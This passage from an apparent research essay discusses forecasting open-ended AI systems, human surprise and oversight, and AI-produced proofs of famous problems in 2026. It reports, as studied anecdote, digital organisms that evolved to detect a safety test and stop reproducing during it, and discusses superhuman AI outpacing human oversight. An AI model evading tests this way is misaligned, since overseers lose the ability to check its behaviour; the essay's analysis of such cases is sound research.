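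Every model underestimates large changes, as Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes, but this isn't necessarily a fault, because an unsure forecaster should predict changes closer to the average than the most extreme outcomes. The last column, R² divided by the slope, shows how much the score changed for each unit of change a model predicted. A well-calibrated forecaster would have a value of 1. All five models are below 1, so their forecasts were too extreme for the information behind them, and when a model predicted a big change, the actual change was usually smaller.

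The forecasts also covered only one experiment ahead, and the models were given the next idea. To foresee where an AI research system is heading, an observer would also have to predict the ideas, including those that follow from the results of earlier ones.

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether being clever or being well informed helps an observer more. They used 2,653 records of experiments on training and running language models. The observer predicted how much each tested change would help and was scored on how well its predicted ranking matched the real one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Seeing the results of earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average score from 0.506 to 0.774.

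In one comparison of 13 language models, an observer's strength depended mostly on whether it had the records. Scores ranged from −0.362 to 0.621 without the records and from 0.638 to 0.896 with them, so the lowest-scoring model with the records beat the highest-scoring model without them. Giving one model much more time to reason raised its score from 0.609 to 0.648, while giving it the records and little time to reason raised it to 0.892.

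These results are also rare evidence about learnability, because they show that a longer history of experiments makes later ones easier to predict. But the strict condition requires prediction to improve every time the history grows. Wang and colleagues also tried adding records from other settings. For one target system, these improved the ranking from 0.72 to 0.78 but increased the average size of the errors by about 8 per cent, so whether the extra history helped depended on the loss used.

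### Results chosen because they surprise a language model

Studies so far have tested whether a stronger observer can predict a given set of results. AutoDiscovery, a program from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, searches for results that one observer predicts incorrectly. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) gave the program 21 real datasets on subjects from freshwater fish to mortgages, but no question to answer. It proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it on the data, and uses the outcome to choose what to try next.

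AutoDiscovery measures surprise by asking a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. The reward depends on whether the model's average belief crosses one half. For example, if the model gives the answer "true" eight times out of ten beforehand and never afterwards, its average belief falls below one half and the result counts as a surprise. With 500 hypotheses per dataset, AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprises than other search methods.

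Agarwal and colleagues then had three people with advanced degrees in science or engineering judge each finding. These judges were surprised by 67 per cent of the results that AutoDiscovery had found this way. The figure was 11 per cent when the program instead searched for hypotheses that the language model rated as surprising when asked directly. How often a result reverses the model's beliefs is therefore a much better guide to human surprise than the model's direct rating.

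The other third of the results matters more for the relative view of novelty. These results surprised the language model but not the people, as we would expect if the people were the stronger observers of them. The model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, and a newer one might predict the results better. However, people's familiarity with the subject made little difference. Those with high familiarity shared the model's surprise in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for those with low familiarity.

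Finding a result unsurprising is weaker evidence of foresight than forecasting it. Someone who isn't surprised may have had no expectation, or may only think in hindsight that they expected it.

### Forecasts about AI and mathematics

Forecasts with a date on them avoid this problem. In early 2022, the AI risk writers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published estimates of the chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal score. Christiano's log loss was more than 3.6 bits and Yudkowsky's was less than 2.7. One event is not enough to tell who is the stronger forecaster, and both thought the outcome unlikely.

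Neither estimate concerned which problems the AI would solve, or how. This distinction matters even more for the famous open problems that AI systems solved in the autumn of 2026, such as the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose that a year earlier someone had given even odds that AI would solve at least one of ten famous problems, and had thought each equally likely to be the first. Their loss would be 1 bit for predicting that AI would solve at least one, and 4.3 bits for predicting which it would solve first, because they gave each problem a one in 20 chance of being solved first.

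Predicting roughly how a problem would be solved, such as which branch of mathematics the method would come from, might take only a few more bits. But the argument about inventing the wheel applies to the details, since anyone who could forecast the actual proof could have published it first. So a forecaster can expect many results, and even rank the problems most likely to be solved, while having almost no idea what the proofs will contain.

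People often make broad forecasts from trends, leaving out almost everything about the individual artifacts, just as someone can predict an insurance company's total claims without knowing whose house will burn down.

### What hindsight does to surprises

Researchers often tell stories about programs that did something nobody expected. In 2020 Joel Lehman and colleagues published a well-known collection of these stories from digital evolution, in which programs compete and reproduce with random changes. In one, a researcher wanted fast-moving simulated creatures, and evolution produced tall ones that gained speed by falling over. In another, Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction by testing each mutant separately and removing any that reproduced too quickly. The organisms evolved to detect the test and stop reproducing during it.

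Dharna and colleagues, including Lehman, have extended the collection to other kinds of AI with 26 cases from over 100 researchers. Sixteen of the cases are new first-hand accounts. The cases show that experts are sometimes badly wrong about what their own systems will do.

Collected anecdotes of surprise cannot show how often surprises occur, because people don't write down the many runs that went as planned. They also don't show that nobody could have foreseen the outcomes. Readers who find the falling creatures an obvious consequence of rewarding speed already know what happened, so their reaction doesn't show that a more careful observer would have predicted it. In a fair test, the observer would see only the reward and the simulator's physics, and would have to list the likely outcomes in advance.

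A list of possible tricks could also be too long to help the researcher, even if it included this one. Scoring forecasts by their probabilities deals with this problem, because a forecaster who spreads belief over a thousand possibilities can give each only a low probability.

### An experiment with two observers

None of these studies compares how well two observers forecast one long-running, open-ended AI system at increasing distances into the future. The cellular automata restart for every prediction. The Move 37 example covers a single position. BrainBench and its successors use separate experiments, and even the sequences in Bansal and colleagues' study end after two steps.

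*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a suitable existing system, a simulated world in which agents based on language models move around a grid, look for food, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts that remain after they die, and later agents can read and change these texts. In the published runs, the agents developed ways of cooperating, divided up work and tried to set up forms of government. Another AI program, the "AI Anthropologist", watches without interfering and afterwards interprets what happened, but it makes no forecasts.

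A direct test could turn such spectators into forecasters. It would need several parts:

1. Researchers start perhaps 100 copies of the same world with different random numbers, since the expected loss is an average over many copies.
2. Before any copy runs, they fix what the observers must predict. One target should be broad, such as whether the agents will have written rules for sharing food by a certain date. Another should be detailed, such as the wording of a particular text.
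3. After 100, 200 and 400 texts, each observer gives probabilities for texts 10, 100 and 1,000 places further on. The forecasts stay sealed so that the agents cannot react to them.
4. The researchers keep a frozen version of each observer from each of these times and let another version go on learning.

The observers could include newcomers, specialists in such simulations, and language models of different strengths, some with access to the world's code. Another could be a program that runs the world forward many times from a saved state, with new random numbers each time, as Ecoffet and colleagues suggest for other open-ended searches. The spread of outcomes would show roughly how much is unpredictable to anyone who doesn't know the random numbers.

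The relative view would gain support if a frozen newcomer's loss kept reaching new highs at longer horizons while a specialist or a stronger model still predicted the same texts well. If every observer's loss rose together and stayed close to that of the program with the saved state, the remaining surprise would be mostly chance, and a stronger observer would not help. If that program did much better than every other observer, there would be more to foresee, and the question would be which observers had the resources to foresee it.

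The experiment needs a simple baseline, such as a forecast that the future will contain the same mixture of texts as the past. Without one, a strong model might seem to have foresight only because the world had stopped producing anything new. The researchers should also use new runs, because the data from the published runs are freely available and later language models may have trained on them. The observers should include models other than the one that drives the agents, since a model might be unusually good at predicting its own style of writing.

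Even a clear result would cover only the horizons tested, while the novelty condition concerns every future artifact. But a reliable forecast of the next thousand artifacts may be more useful to the people who use a system than a proof about all of them.

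## Whether a stronger observer's forecast makes the system predictable to people

Suppose an experiment like this found a forecaster, perhaps another AI, that predicts a system well where everyone else fails. The system would be predictable to that forecaster, but the people who rely on the system wouldn't benefit until they received a forecast, and how much they benefited would depend on what they could do with it.

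If people receive the forecast and understand it, they and the forecaster in effect form one observer. Hughes and colleagues allow for this, since they count AI systems and groups such as companies and governments as possible observers. If the forecast is good enough, the system is no longer novel to this joint observer, and people are surprised by the forecast instead of the artifact. If people receive the forecast but don't understand it, they must take its conclusion on trust. So the system seems either to stop being open-ended for them or to stay beyond their understanding.

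### When people understand the forecast

In the walk with the hidden list, Ben has an exact copy of the list and Ann does not. Each step is a coin toss to Ann, so it gives her 1 bit of surprise. If Ben reads out the next 100 entries, she gets 100 bits of surprise from his message and none from the steps themselves. Her total surprise is the same, but it comes earlier. This holds for any complete forecast from a source that Ann fully trusts, because the probability she gives to hearing "the next artifact will be x" is the probability she gives to x.

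If Ben gave Ann his whole list, the walk would stop being novel to her. If he only ever told her the next 100 steps, it would stay novel. Like the observer of the announced walk, she would learn each step early, but her error at longer horizons would keep reaching new highs.

### When people have to trust the forecast

The DeepMind formula measures only how good a prediction is, so it doesn't require anyone to understand the prediction. Just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing any astronomy, Ann could score as well as Ben by copying his forecasts, though she needs a reason to copy them.

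She doesn't have to trust him completely. Suppose she gives weight r to the forecaster's probability and the remaining weight to her own:

p = r × (forecaster's probability) + (1 − r) × (her own probability)

Ann's cross-entropy loss is then at most log₂(1/r) bits more than the forecaster's, and at most log₂(1/(1 − r)) bits more than it would have been without help. If r is one half, both limits are 1 bit. In that case, if Ann gave an artifact a 0.1 per cent chance and the forecaster gave it 99 per cent, her loss when it appears falls from about 10 bits to about 1.

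If Ann cares only about her average score, half-trusting a forecaster therefore gets her most of the benefit at little risk. But someone who must either release a new molecule or destroy it can't compromise in this way.

### Forecasting only whether an artifact is harmful

A forecast of a single feature avoids the first half of the dilemma, because people can understand the forecast "the next artifact will be harmful" without knowing anything else about the artifact. If one artifact in 1,000 is harmful, learning whether the next one is harmful removes only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty on average, while its design might contain thousands of bits. People can therefore foresee harm even if the designs keep surprising them.

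The second half of the dilemma remains, because people who don't understand an artifact can't check the forecaster's verdict on it. Suppose the forecaster flags 99 per cent of harmful artifacts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 out of 100,000 artifacts are harmful, it flags 99 of those and 999 harmless ones, so only 9 per cent of the flagged artifacts are harmful. Someone who understood the artifacts might be able to sort the 99 from the 999, but everyone else has to discard all 1,098 or risk keeping a harmful one.

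Sheth and colleagues turn their threshold for expected harm into a formula for how a verdict of safety can fail. If Rₜ(A) is the harm that an observer at time t expects from artifact A, and ε is the threshold, certification fails when there is an artifact A′ and a later one A* such that:

Rₜ(A′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A*) > ε

They intend this to show that artifacts which people judge safe now may be a poor guide to later, stranger ones. But both estimates come from the observer's model at time t. The formula therefore describes someone who can already tell that A* is too dangerous, which is a successful warning. The worrying case is one in which the observer expects little harm from A* and is wrong:

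Rₜ(A*) ≤ ε and h(A*) > ε

Here h(A*) is the harm that A* actually does. A single case like this might be bad luck, but frequent cases would show that the estimates were too low. They could be too low because they cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include.

### What a good record is worth

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow because the experts have usually been right. They could trust a forecaster for the same reason if someone checked its verdicts. Suppose it has called 300 artifacts harmless and been right every time. If future artifacts resemble those 300, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of such verdicts are wrong. In general, this upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n after n verdicts without a mistake, so lowering it to one in a million would take about three million correct verdicts in a row.

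People can't assume that an open-ended system's future artifacts will resemble its past ones. Suppose Dora also forecasts the walk, but her copy of the list stops after 10,000 entries. For the first 10,000 steps her record is as perfect as Ben's, and on the next step she can only guess. Scoring their forecasts before that point could not distinguish the two, but looking at their lists would. People therefore need to know something about how a forecaster works, as well as how often it has been right.

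Scoring the forecaster separately on the artifacts least like any earlier ones would help. If its accuracy fell only slightly on those, people would have some reason to trust it on the next strange artifact, though not on one far stranger than any in the record.

To measure the forecaster's accuracy, people also have to find out which of its forecasts were correct. If they destroy every artifact it flags as harmful, they never learn how many were harmless. If a harm takes ten years to appear, they can only check "harmless" verdicts that are at least ten years old.

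Forecasts can be badly wrong about a striking artifact even shortly before it appears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035. One miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since well-judged forecasts sometimes miss by years. But AI systems had been solving famous problems for months by then, so the forecasters had plenty of warning.

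### Why human observers come first

If an AI forecaster can predict a system but people can't, whether the system counts as predictable depends on which observer is chosen. Hughes and colleagues call people the "pre-eminent" class of observers, mainly because researchers want artifacts that are valuable to individuals and society. Looking only for such artifacts also greatly narrows the search. They also allow other observers, so that the definition can cover biological evolution and AI systems that exceed human abilities.

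They also have a safety reason. A superhuman AI might remember far more than a person can, so it could keep finding its own artifacts novel and learnable long after people had lost track of them. Its judgement that it was still open-ended would not then be evidence that people could oversee it.

A system that people can no longer learn from is not open-ended for them, so Hughes and colleagues want an open-ended system to "bring human observers along with it". One way is to study a finished system and explain its behaviour. They expect this to take a formidable effort in each new domain unless AI can do much of the explaining. The other way is to design the system to teach people as it runs.

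This suggests that a stronger observer could teach people to make better predictions themselves, rather than leave them dependent on its next forecast. How much teaching reduces the need for trust depends on how much people can learn from a program that is much better than they are.

### What people learned from Go and chess programs

The largest study of this question covers professional Go players before and after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 in professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo, an open-source Go program, to find the move it would have played and to estimate the chance of winning after each of the two. They scored the player's move as 100 minus the percentage-point gap between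 those chances, so a move that left the player two points less likely to win than KataGo's move scored 98.

The quality of human Go play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the programs arrived, the move that first made a game different from all earlier games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards it was 0.09 points worse, because these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60.

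Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 40 per cent of all the human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the improvement remained when the researchers excluded those moves. It also appeared in moves 21 to 50, although 99 per cent of games had reached a position new to the records by move 21. Players also answered better just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would not have helped. So memorising can't explain all of the improvement, though the study doesn't prove that greater novelty caused the better play.

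Hughes and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can raise their win rate against AlphaGo by learning from it. But the games were between human professionals, so the study doesn't measure win rates against AlphaGo and is only indirect evidence for the learnability condition.

An experiment with chess players comes closer to that condition. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity that seemed to represent chess ideas. They kept the ideas that another network could learn from example positions and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

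The right answer to a puzzle was the move AlphaZero chose, so the grandmasters were in effect getting better at predicting AlphaZero. That is what learnability requires, at least for one round of teaching. However, only four players took part, and practice at this kind of puzzle may account for part of the gain. The researchers had also already discarded the ideas they couldn't teach to a network. The result shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge, but not how much of it they can't learn. The four players were also among the best in the world, so a weaker player might have learned nothing.

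### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematics of autumn 2026 is a harder test, because the outputs are far longer than a game of Go. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, with no accompanying paper in English. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

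The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that the code proves the right statement and running it through several independent checking programs. Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, given the usual foundations of mathematics.

This weakens the second half of the dilemma. Mathematicians need to trust only the checking programs, rather than Claude or Alpöge. These programs are much simpler than the proof, and anyone can examine them. But a program can't check a forecast that an artifact will be harmless, because nobody has defined "harmless" precisely enough.

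A smaller incident that day shows another way to reduce how much people must take on trust. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. A mathematician can check such a report by reading the step it points to, even if the whole draft would take months to read.

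People can check a proof without learning from it. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which Terence Tao posted in September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving problems used to be a good proxy because solving a famous one almost always required new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain why this has changed. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding anything, from an intelligible one, which lets people grasp why the theorem is true. The two usually came together because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without grasping some of the ideas behind it, but an AI can now produce a logical proof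 that isn't intelligible.

Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objects in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully understood, and that machine-made proofs add to their tools in the same way. He is right about theorems. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, and showed that it always gives the right answer if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof covers the form the test needs, so anyone can now rely on the test without reading the proof.

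Even an unread proof lets people predict that results which assumed the hypothesis will hold. But to predict which other problems the same method could solve, they need the ideas behind the proof, and these were mostly still missing a week after the release. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted proofs from the same day by how well people have digested them, and puts this one last. Tao expects digesting it to take some time, but notes that mathematicians can at least ask the human author for help.

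Work on simplifying the proof began quickly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that on 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. They also posted a "readable" edition, which is about four times as long as the short one. Shortening a proof and making it easier to understand are evidently different tasks, so the length of a description may not be a good measure of what people have learned.

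Rubinstein is also writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems, and it had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses, none of which it yet proves outright. Readers can follow part of the argument in the guide but must still rely on the Lean code for the rest.

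A risk with explanations like this is that people may understand a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that this happened with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, but the two do not correspond, so someone who studied the written proof could not rely on the Lean check to verify it.

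The Riemann proof is therefore fully checkable but, so far, only partly learnable. Whether it meets the learnability condition for mathematicians depends on their forecasts, which nobody has measured yet. Researchers could give the guide to some number theorists and not to others, then ask both groups which problems on a fixed list AI systems will solve next and by what methods. If those who read the guide forecast no better than the others, the guide would not yet have made the system's next proofs easier for them to predict, even though they could rely on the proof it explains.
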